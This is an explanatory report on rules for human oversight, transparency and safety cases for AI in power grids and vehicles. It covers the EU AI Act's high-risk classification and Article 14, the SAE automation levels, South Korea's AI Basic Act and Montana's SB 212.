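# Human oversight, transparency and safety-case rules for AI in power grids and vehicles

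## How AI is used in grids and vehicles, and what kinds of rule govern it

Electricity companies and carmakers use artificial intelligence (AI) in systems whose failure can cut off power or injure people. Regulators have begun to require that people supervise these systems, that the companies behind them keep records and report failures, and that manufacturers provide evidence that their products are safe. Vehicle regulators write rules about the driving system, while grid regulators mostly write rules about companies and their control-room staff. Many of the grid rules are older than the AI tools now arriving in control rooms. In both industries, how fast a system acts determines what a human supervisor can do.

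### How a grid stays in balance

Generators have to supply as much power as customers draw from moment to moment. Engineers track this balance using the grid's frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second (60 in North America, 50 in Europe). NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), an explanatory text by the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards, describes each large grid as, in effect, one machine, with every generator turning in step. When customers draw more than the generators supply, the machine slows and the frequency drops. A surplus of supply speeds it up and raises the frequency.

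A large generator fails somewhere every day. If a short circuit is the cause, protection relays first detect the fault and open a circuit breaker, typically within tens of milliseconds, because a fault current that flows much longer can wreck equipment. The remaining generators then give up some of the energy in their spinning mass, which slows the fall in frequency. Governors halt the fall. Like cruise control in a car, a governor detects that its machine has slowed and automatically feeds it more power, within milliseconds to seconds. In one event on the western grid that NERC plots, the frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss. If frequency falls too far, another set of relays disconnects blocks of customers within seconds or less.

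Governors stop the decline in frequency but do not return it to 60 hertz. Automatic generation control does that over roughly one to ten minutes. This software gathers readings every two to six seconds and signals selected power stations to produce more or less. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an area has agreed to import 300 megawatts (MW) but is importing 310, and the frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz. The area is importing 10 MW more than agreed, which counts as −10. At a setting of 50 MW per tenth of a hertz, its share of lowering the frequency is a 5 MW cut in generation, which counts as +5. The net error is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more.

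Operators work during those same minutes and the hours that follow, adjusting output by hand and arranging reserves for the next failure. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), teaching material from an association of grid specialists, also describes controls that work in seconds as autonomous and those that work in minutes as often needing an operator's input.

### Where AI fits on that scale

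The published uses of AI in power grids are mostly in slower tasks. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a technical brochure from CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, lists forecasting of demand and generation, maintenance planning, and decision support for operators. Forecasts run hours or days ahead, so although a bad one can be expensive, operators usually have time to notice it.

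Anomaly detection is used closer to real time. A single disturbance can set off many alarms at once, and someone has to work out which ones matter. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, has opened a tool called aLLarMa for testing. It ranks alarms and answers operators' questions about them in plain English. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents another alarm tool, developed by a US national laboratory, that runs its AI model on local computers. Such a tool might warn a control room that an outage is coming, leaving the operator some minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

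Some software recommends switching. It proposes opening or closing particular breakers so that power flows around an overloaded line, and the operator decides whether to accept the proposal. Control rooms already use AI for decision support. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, by Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, gives the example of GridOptions at the transmission company TenneT. The newest variety is the AI agent. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) profiles a product in which an agent starts and runs the control room's analysis programs itself, then briefs the operator. The operator still makes the decision, but bases it on studies that the operator did not choose to run.

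Governors and automatic generation control already act on their own, but they follow fixed rules that an engineer can check on paper. A controller that had learned its behaviour from data could, in the same role, act before an operator had read or questioned its output. None of the tools named above has that kind of control.

### Who is driving

The engineers' association SAE International sets out the standard vocabulary for vehicles in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the human and the system divide the driving.

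| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who is driving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake for a moment | The human | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The human | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The human, who must keep watching | Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within set conditions, and asks a person to take over when it cannot continue | The system, until the person takes over | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
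| 4 | Performs the whole task within set conditions, and can bring itself to a safe stop | The system | Waymo robotaxi |
| 5 | The same, wherever and whenever a typical driver could manage | The system | No commercial example |

The most important legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, the technology only supports a driver. From Level 3 upwards it is an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while active. Regulators and journalists commonly call Level 2 "driver assistance", although SAE gives that name to Level 1. The "set conditions" in the table are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work.

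A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 on a motorway. It describes the role the design gives a person, regardless of what that person does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver under SAE International's scheme. The roles are technical, and SAE International expressly notes that they do not settle legal questions, which leaves each legislature to decide who is responsible for a crash at Level 3 or 4.

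Level 2 systems have become capable enough to confuse buyers. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven) describes a system that takes the car to an address through San Francisco traffic while the driver supervises. Mercedes calls it "Level 2++", and selected owners in California get early access in December 2026. Chinese carmakers have advertised "L2.5" and "L2.9", labels that Gasgoo complains nobody had to verify (*Mandatory NOA Standards Loom*, 2026). J3016 doesn't define any of these levels, and the human is driving in all of these cars.

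Level 3 is unusual both technically and commercially. The person in the driver's seat becomes a fallback user, who may look away from the road but must take over when the ADS prompts them. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW's version cost 6,000 euros and let drivers do other things at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes. BMW dropped it from the 7 Series in 2026, and Mercedes removed its own from the S-Class. In November BMW was still blaming weak demand but continuing development, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. China's government, by contrast, granted its first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025 and was preparing a second batch by October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). The market research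 firm TechInsights (2026) regards the Chinese programme as tightly regulated trials, at low speed and in a single lane, rather than commercial launches.

At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over. If the system cannot continue, it must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself, usually a safe stop (SAE and many laws say "minimal risk condition"). Level 4 ride services already operate commercially. In October 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail its driverless cars. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Level 5 remains an illustration in SAE's text, in which an owner sends the empty car to the airport to collect the family.

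### Three ways to supervise a machine

In law, human oversight is a duty to have people able to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. The duty covers very different jobs. A person may approve each action before it happens (human-in-the-loop), watch the system work and step in when something looks wrong (human-on-the-loop), or only set the limits in advance and review the results afterwards (human-in-command). These common labels appear in AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from New Zealand. Scholars also use them and add a fourth, human-out-of-the-loop, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses for AI designed to run without direct human input.

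On a grid, the form of human oversight depends largely on how much time there is to act. An operator has minutes to accept or reject a proposed switching action, and so can approve each one. The same operator monitors automatic generation control and can intervene. Nobody can intervene in a governor's response half a second after a power station fails, so engineers choose its settings beforehand and study its performance later. A law that required human approval of each action at that speed would in practice ban automatic control of this kind.

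Vehicles fit the scheme less neatly. A Level 2 driver watches and intervenes, sometimes with a second or less to do so. A robotaxi company sets limits, such as the streets and weather its cars may drive in, and reviews what happened. The fallback user at Level 3 has neither role. SAE International states that this person need not supervise the automated driving system (ADS), only be ready to respond when it issues a request, and that the ADS should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The remote worker who helps a driverless car on request is also on call rather than watching continuously. Rules written for a supervisor who watches continuously are hard to apply to either of them.

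People supervise a system while it runs, and regulators rely on documents for the time before and after. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as carrying passengers on certain city streets at certain speeds. In an audit, someone independent of the work checks whether the company's claims are correct and whether its staff follow its written processes. A system's log automatically records what it detected, what it did or advised, and when a person overrode it. Companies send the regulator an incident report after a crash, outage or other failure, usually by a deadline.

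### Four legal routes

A legislature can regulate AI itself, whichever industry uses it. The main example is the EU AI Act, which sets duties for providers, who develop a system or place it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

Most vehicle law is older and takes one of two routes. Under type approval, the system in Europe and Japan, an authority certifies a vehicle design before anyone can sell it. Mercedes, for example, could let its Level 3 system drive at up to 95 km/h from the end of 2024 because Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, had approved it. Judging the evidence before sale can slow a new design down. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator acts afterwards, by investigating defects and, where it finds one, pressing for or ordering a recall. It therefore depends heavily on learning quickly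 about what goes wrong, and incident reports matter far more than they do under type approval. Self-certification also covers only those aspects of a vehicle for which a federal standard exists.

Electricity regulators work mainly through reliability standards, which are binding technical and operating rules for the companies that run the high-voltage grid, and through licences, which they can attach conditions to or revoke. For example, Texas RE's *BAL-001-TRE-3*, a version of the frequency standard for the Texas grid, applies to the organisation that balances the grid and to the owners and operators of generators, with exemptions for some plants. It does not apply to software suppliers, so a power company that buys an AI tool is still fully responsible for complying, whatever the tool advised.

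Several kinds of rule can apply to one product at once. In California, a robotaxi's maker certifies the vehicle under federal rules, and the company operating it also needs state permits to carry passengers.

### Binding, adopted, proposed, voluntary

A requirement's force depends on whether it is binding, adopted but not yet in force, or only proposed. A binding rule applies now, and breaking it can bring a penalty. An adopted rule not yet in force has a final text and a future start date. Each duty needs its own label, because parts of one law can start years apart. The EU AI Act is already law, but its duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. China's mandatory standard for navigation-based driver assistance also seems to be adopted but not yet in force, since it already had its national standard number when Gasgoo described it as looming in November 2026. A proposal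 is a bill, draft regulation or draft standard. Its drafters can still change or abandon it, and nobody has to comply in the meantime.

Voluntary guidance is the easiest to mistake for law, because official bodies publish so much of it. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical advice on the EU AI Act in its guide to human oversight, but states that the guide is not legally binding. The EU's data protection supervisor says that its own paper on the subject (EDPS, 2025) does not offer a legal interpretation. NERC issues binding standards, but it warns that its balancing document creates no obligations. J3016 is a recommended practice, though a legislature can give its definitions legal force by writing them into a statute. The international edition of J3016, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is still the published version.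 However, a project notice under the same title from DIN, the German standards body, shows that a revision has been in preparation since 2023. When the revision is published, lawmakers who have borrowed the levels will have to decide whether to adopt the new wording.

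## Which grid and vehicle AI the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's duties on human oversight, logging and risk management apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a car (Article 6(1) and Annex I), or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as running the electricity supply (Article 6(2)). Grid software normally qualifies under Annex III and vehicle software under Annex I, with very different consequences.

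The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the fullest account of where the boundary lies. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December, so the draft is still the text to work from. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to follow them.

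### How a grid tool becomes high-risk

To be covered by the Act, software must first be an AI system, which means that it infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A conventional governor follows fixed rules, so it probably does not qualify. Some of the fastest controls on a grid are therefore likely to be outside the Act.

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI that the provider intends as a safety component in the management and operation of certain infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. The intended use is whatever the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents describe. Providers classify their own products, and the authorities can check the result. If a company markets a general-purpose assistant for any control-room task, the European Commission will treat high-risk tasks as part of its purpose, even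 if the terms of service exclude them. A power company that gives a high-risk task to an assistant not classified as high-risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's obligations.

Most of the difficulty lies in the term "safety component". Article 3(14) of the Act has always contained two alternative tests. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both tests when it amended the Act in July 2026, but specified that the first requires the provider to intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article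 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a provider of an optimisation system must still assess the effects of its failure.

For infrastructure, the draft guidelines are narrower than this. The European Commission would count a system as a safety component only if it performs one of six functions:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm;
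- detecting maintenance needs that would create such a risk if nobody acted on them;
- preventing harm;
- controlling or limiting it;
- mitigating its consequences;
- controlling or supervising another safety system.

The assessment must focus on whether the system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. Tools that only inform, support, organise or optimise are excluded, as are tools used solely for cybersecurity. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The failure test does not appear among the six functions, although the Commission applies it to products elsewhere in the same draft. For example, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

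Finally, the Commission reads the Act as covering only AI used by an organisation that a Member State has designated as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. Electricity organisations that could be designated include suppliers, network operators, generators, market operators and companies that run storage or demand response. Point 2 excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, but it could cover those in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant.

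The same system is therefore high-risk at one company and not at another, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The compliance vendor Modulos wrote in *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (May 2026) that many utilities had not yet received a formal designation. Suppliers must classify a product before they sell it, but they may not know which customers are critical entities, because designated companies don't have to tell them. The Commission says that suppliers can choose to build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that buyers can require it in their contracts without explaining why.

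The only remaining exemption for a system that meets all these conditions is Article 6(3), which covers systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, improve something a person has already finished, or look for patterns in past decisions. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a power station is doing more than preparatory work.

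### The electricity examples

The European Commission illustrates its reading with nine uses of AI in electricity supply. It places two inside the high-risk class and seven outside.

| Use of the AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control guarding a site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Detecting anomalies in grid operation to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
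| Warning a control room of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several; the operator acts on it |
| Analysing anomalies in operating data, for instance to improve operations later | No | Only enriches decisions that people make |
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No | Separate systems handle safety |
| Predicting consumption and giving recommendations | No | No direct safety function |
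| Forecasting imbalances, for instance over 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Monitoring grid networks for cyberattacks | No | Used solely for cybersecurity |
| Checking photographs of newly installed meters | No | No direct safety function |

Most of the exclusions are easy to accept. Few people who worry about AI running the grid are worried about a program that spots badly fitted meters. The two anomaly detectors are harder to tell apart. One is excluded and the other is high-risk, yet both search operating data for unusual patterns and leave a person to decide what to do about them. The Commission also excludes detectors whose findings a human operator checks, and that description fits the high-risk tool too. Limiting this exclusion to later analysis might be a workable way to separate the two, since the excluded tool's output can feed into later improvements while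 the high-risk tool supports decisions about critical functions, but the Commission sets no such limit.

The outage warning is harder still to classify. An operator who receives one may switch loads to prevent the outage, which looks much like a decision about load distribution and grid stability. The Commission argues that the warning is only one precaution and is not essential to safe operation. Yet the Commission treats an AI system that spots heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it accepts that the bridge can be managed without the system. It compares the bridge system to an emergency button, an extra safeguard that still counts as a safety component.

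The Commission also reasons that a mistaken warning does not cause an outage. This addresses false alarms but not a tool that fails to warn of a developing failure, which matters if operators have come to rely on it. The Commission does count a missed detection as a danger for the bridge detector, and its guidance on products lists missed detections (false negatives) among the failures that providers should consider.

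The Commission insists that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III, and that a provider cannot escape the high-risk class merely by adding a person to the process. Human involvement can help only to show that the system's task is narrow enough for the Article 6(3) exemption. This also weakens the case for excluding the outage warning, which rests partly on the fact that the warning does not act by itself and only gives the control room more options.

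The Commission may be classifying software by whether it advises or controls, regardless of whether anyone supervises it, which would reconcile these positions. A breaker controller would then be high-risk even under close supervision, and an unsupervised forecasting tool would still be excluded. But the examples do not follow that principle consistently. Detection alone is one of the six safety functions, and the high-risk anomaly detector only supports decisions. A real-time translation tool that helps transport control-centre staff talk to drivers is also included, although it controls nothing. Yet the Commission excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can detect problems but cannot intervene.

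Maintenance tools are treated with the same inconsistency. The list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts, but software that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines is excluded because independent safety systems remain in place. Those backups could explain the exclusion, but the same reasoning would let a provider argue for excluding almost any tool on a well-protected grid.

GridOptions, TenneT's tool for advising operators on switching, matches none of the nine examples. Its advice on moving power away from an overloaded line resembles the high-risk detector's support for load distribution, but an operator accepts or rejects each proposal, as with the outage warning. A provider could use the draft to argue either that such a tool is high-risk or that it is not.

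### Narrow or broad?

The best argument for a narrow high-risk class is that nearly everything on a grid is connected. A poor demand forecast can leave too little generation available, and a misleading market signal can make the shortage worse. If any possible contribution to a blackout were enough, the class would include most of the software a grid company uses and would no longer single out the dangerous systems. Requiring a direct link avoids that and fits the aim of the European Union's legislators, who wrote in the Omnibus that the old definition could stretch the class further than the risks justified.

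The cost of heavy compliance work could also persuade a small network operator to do without an outage-warning tool, so a rule meant to make AI safer could leave operators with less information. If a warning fails, relays and governors will still act.

The main objection is that, for infrastructure, the draft guidelines apply only one of the two tests in the Act's definition. That approach became harder to defend in July, because Article 6(1b) now provides that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", and it applies throughout the Act, including to Annex III. The draft predates that final wording. Guidelines cannot remove a test that the legislature has just restated, so the Commission will have to explain how its six functions fit with Article 6(1b).

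The Commission accepts that a malfunction in the imbalance forecasting system could mislead traders and operators, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, yet it excludes the system because the link to harm is indirect. The exclusion is defensible under the new article, because "would endanger" is a demanding test and a bad 15-minute forecast will usually cause financial losses rather than deaths. That argument is weaker for a tool that operators rely on to warn them of a spreading failure.

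A test centred on physical integrity is also a poor fit for electricity. Relays disconnect lines to protect equipment, so a blackout can leave every transformer undamaged while heating and medical devices stop working. According to the Commission, point 2 exists because infrastructure failures can endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life. Loss of supply is the obvious way a grid failure could do this.

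The human oversight duty is meant to ensure that people can understand and question an AI system, which is especially useful when they act on its advice. Yet the draft places several advisory tools outside the duty, partly because an operator makes the decision.

Excluding forecasts, meter checks and after-the-fact analysis seems sound. The exclusion of outage warnings is much less secure, and a court could reject it even if the final guidelines keep it. A company selling anomaly detection for live grid operation would be unwise to rely on the more favourable of two nearly identical examples.

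### Why carmakers escape most of the Act

Vehicle software often qualifies easily as a safety component. The European Commission gives lane assistance as one example. Its maker may intend only to make driving more pleasant, but unexpected steering could cause a collision and injure people, which satisfies the failure test. Article 6(1) also requires that the product need a third-party conformity assessment, an independent check before sale. In type approval, an authority does this check. An automated driving system (ADS) seems an even clearer case.

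The high-risk label changes very little for the carmaker. The high-risk requirements apply directly only to products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys, and vehicles are listed in Section B. Under Article 2(2), as amended in July, only Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112 apply to Section B products. Three articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trial schemes) can also apply, but only once vehicle law includes the high-risk requirements.

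Article 14, on human oversight, is not among them, so it does not bind a company that makes a Level 3 car. It also does not bind a robotaxi operator as the deployer of the ADS, because the carve-out depends on the type of system, not on who uses it. Rules for remote workers who assist driverless cars therefore have to come from vehicle or traffic law.

The Act affects vehicles indirectly. Its closing articles, which have applied since 27 July 2026, amend the EU's type-approval laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules. The Commission need not copy those requirements, and the obligation falls on it rather than on carmakers. In the preamble to the Omnibus, EU legislators said they expected sector laws to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but they gave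 no date for vehicles. For machinery, which the Omnibus moved from Section A to Section B, the Commission must adopt the corresponding requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

This arrangement avoids some duplicate work, since type approval already has its own tests, authorities and penalties. A general oversight article would also fit some vehicles poorly, because a Level 3 fallback user is allowed to stop watching the road. However, the protection depends on the detailed rules the Commission eventually writes. Until then, Article 60a lets Member States permit road tests that check systems against Articles 8 to 15, provided they first adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission.

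The Act treats AI that manages road traffic differently from AI in vehicles, because Annex III lists road traffic alongside electricity. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights. They also include a control system that gives some road users priority at junctions, since its failure could cause collisions or block ambulances. Analytics that study traffic flow but do not directly trigger changes are not high-risk. The critical-entity condition also applies, so the high-risk class is limited to the systems of designated road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems. The Act's oversight duty could therefore cover the AI that controls a traffic light but not the AI in a car at the same junction.

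### When the duties begin

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including those for grids and road traffic, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, though this has little direct effect on carmakers because of the Section B carve-out.

The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding duties.

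Many systems will stay outside the duties even after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date becomes subject to the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. EU legislators explained in the Omnibus that this protection covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a grid-stability tool in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. That gives suppliers a reason to get products onto the market before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards. If a supplier retrains its model every few months, somebody will have to judge when the changes become significant.

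High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities are the exception. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. State-owned grid companies will need to work out whether they count as public authorities under this rule. The Commission's draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems, but the Omnibus has replaced that date.

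## What AI laws require of people who supervise grid AI

From 2 December 2027, companies that sell new high-risk AI systems for electricity supply in the EU will have to design them so that people can oversee them. Power companies that use these systems will have to assign people to do this. A comparable duty has applied in South Korea since January 2026. Montana's legislators considered requiring an off switch for AI that controls infrastructure, but chose to require a written policy instead.

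### Five abilities

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly a rule about design. A provider must build a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The 2026 amendments left the article's wording alone, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

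- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

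The AI Act qualifies the whole list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can therefore argue that some items matter less for its product. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. It has no such requirement for electricity, so the Act does not prevent one operator from making a decision alone, such as disconnecting a town.

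### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Providers can meet the oversight duty by building measures into the system, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and check that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

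These duties fall on the company, not on the individual operator. The Act doesn't specify a qualification or a number of training hours, and it leaves operator certification to electricity law.

Providers can specify a safeguard instead of building one, which gives them an easier option. A provider could write a manual that tells operators to verify every recommendation, even if the system usually gives two minutes' notice and a proper check takes five. The deployer can organise its own staff, but it can't lengthen the notice. Such a product should fail Article 14, which requires the provider to enable people to oversee the system, not merely tell them to. The wording is open to dispute, though, and a provider would probably cite the phrase "appropriate and proportionate".

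Regulators may not see these arrangements in advance. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights, describe their human oversight measures and notify the authority of the results, but it exempts infrastructure systems, including those for electricity.

Tools outside the high-risk class, which in the Commission's draft include outage warnings, carry a much weaker duty under Article 4, which applies to providers and deployers generally. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, meaning able to understand and use AI. Since July 2026, they have instead had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. The European Union's legislators justified the change partly by the burden on smaller companies.

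### An example: advice to cut off customers

Suppose a storm has knocked out two transmission lines and a third is overloaded. An AI system predicts that the third line will fail in six minutes and recommends disconnecting 150 MW of customers in one district. An operator can use advice like this only when a problem builds up over minutes. The Commission's draft guidelines would probably classify the system as high-risk if the network company is a designated critical entity.

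An operator who acts on a wrong prediction blacks out a district unnecessarily, but waiting when the prediction is right may let the failure spread.

Operators need to understand most of how the system behaves before the storm. For example, they need to know whether the provider tested it with two lines out of service, and what it does when readings from a substation arrive late. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, but an average over ordinary days is of little use for judging its accuracy during a storm. A good screen would show which readings are missing and warn the operator when conditions fall outside the tested range. Article 14 doesn't require that warning, but an operator probably couldn't detect "unexpected performance" without something similar.

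The second ability clearly applies here, because the Act singles out systems that give recommendations when it mentions automation bias. It requires only that the operator be able to remain aware of a tendency to over-rely on the system, and a provider might claim that a training slide and an on-screen notice achieve that. A more serious design could show the line loadings before the recommendation, or explain what would happen if the operator waited. Article 14 leaves that choice to the provider. It also doesn't expressly mention the opposite problem, an operator who ignores a correct warning after several false ones.

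To interpret the output, the operator must know what any probability on the screen refers to. An 80% figure could be the chance that the line fails or the chance that disconnecting customers prevents the failure. The operator would also want to know whether 75 MW might be enough. But the Act requires instructions on explaining outputs only "where applicable", and Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available". Neither provision clearly obliges a provider to explain each recommendation.

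Rejecting the advice is technically easy, since the operator only has to not act on it. The difficulty is organisational, because an operator who needs a manager's permission to refuse, or expects to be disciplined for refusing, has little authority. Reversal also has limits, because reconnecting the district does not undo the interruption.

Article 14 does not expressly forbid a system that disconnects the customers itself unless the operator objects within sixty seconds. The operator can still override the system, but has only a minute to find a reason to object, and the system needs no further approval to proceed. The Act sets no minimum time for a decision, so a regulator would have to judge whether such oversight is effective. A European technical standard could eventually suggest a minimum. If the operator had only half a second, oversight would have to work through settings chosen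 beforehand, as it does for a governor. The words "as appropriate" probably allow this, but the Act does not settle the point.

The stop function is simple only if the system just gives advice, because stopping it then removes the advice without changing the grid. Even then, the screen must clearly show that the system is off, or operators could mistake an empty alarm panel for a sign that there are no problems.

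If the system disconnects customers in three stages, stopping it after the first could leave people without power and the line still overloaded. A sensible stop function would complete or reverse the current stage, block the next one and list which customers are already disconnected. Article 14 requires the AI system to halt in a safe state, but the grid may still be unsafe when it does. Someone must then run the grid without the AI system. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but Article 26 does not expressly require the deployer to practise working without the AI system.

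### South Korea: broader coverage, but of whom?

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in one of several listed areas. In the English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the first area is the supply of energy, as defined in Korea's Energy Act. The list also includes nuclear power, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, whereas the EU's infrastructure category largely excludes it.

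This definition does not depend on whether the system is a safety component or whether its user is a critical entity. It could therefore cover an outage warning that the European Commission would exclude, if the warning could significantly affect life or safety. The government weighs the area of use, the severity of the risk and the potential to infringe fundamental rights. The Asia Business Daily reported that, under the draft decree, a company that was unsure could ask for confirmation and receive an answer within 30 days. Some critics considered the definition much too narrow. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would damage competitiveness.

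According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the company responsible for a high-impact system must provide a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. It must also give a meaningful explanation of the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and document its safety measures. For the load-shedding tool, that would mean giving an operator a working way to intervene and explaining why the system chose that district. The duty to explain seems firmer than the EU's, which is qualified by "where applicable".

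The practical detail of South Korea's AI Basic Act is in the lower-level rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy that runs from the Act to a decree, ministry notices and finally guidelines. The notices specify how companies should comply, and the non-binding guidelines add checklists and examples. The government also planned a guidance period before imposing fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

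It is less clear who has the supervision duty. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the regulated companies are those that develop and provide AI and those that use a developer's AI to provide products or services. A network company that buys a load-shedding tool for its own control room sells electricity, not an AI service. On that description it may only be a customer, and the duty would then fall on its supplier. In the EU, deployer duties would bind the network company directly.

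ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act gives little detail on which companies each requirement covers. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*, a 2026 law review article, treats this as something the ministry adjusted through rulemaking, under the heading "Tweaking Who Protects Whom". If network companies count only as customers under the Act, it could require a stop button without requiring anyone in the control room to know when to press it. Electricity law would have to add that second requirement.

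### How Montana dropped its off switch

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), the Right to Compute Act, required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They had to consider what a shutdown might disrupt. They also had to adopt a risk management policy, review it every year and test it, with a fallback that would let the facility keep running without the AI. The bill went further than Article 14 by addressing what happens after the AI is shut down.

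The Montana Legislature removed all of those duties in the next version of the bill. According to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), a Senate committee approved an amended bill 13 to 0 in February 2025, and the full Senate then passed it 50 to 0. The House vote in March was 61 to 38.

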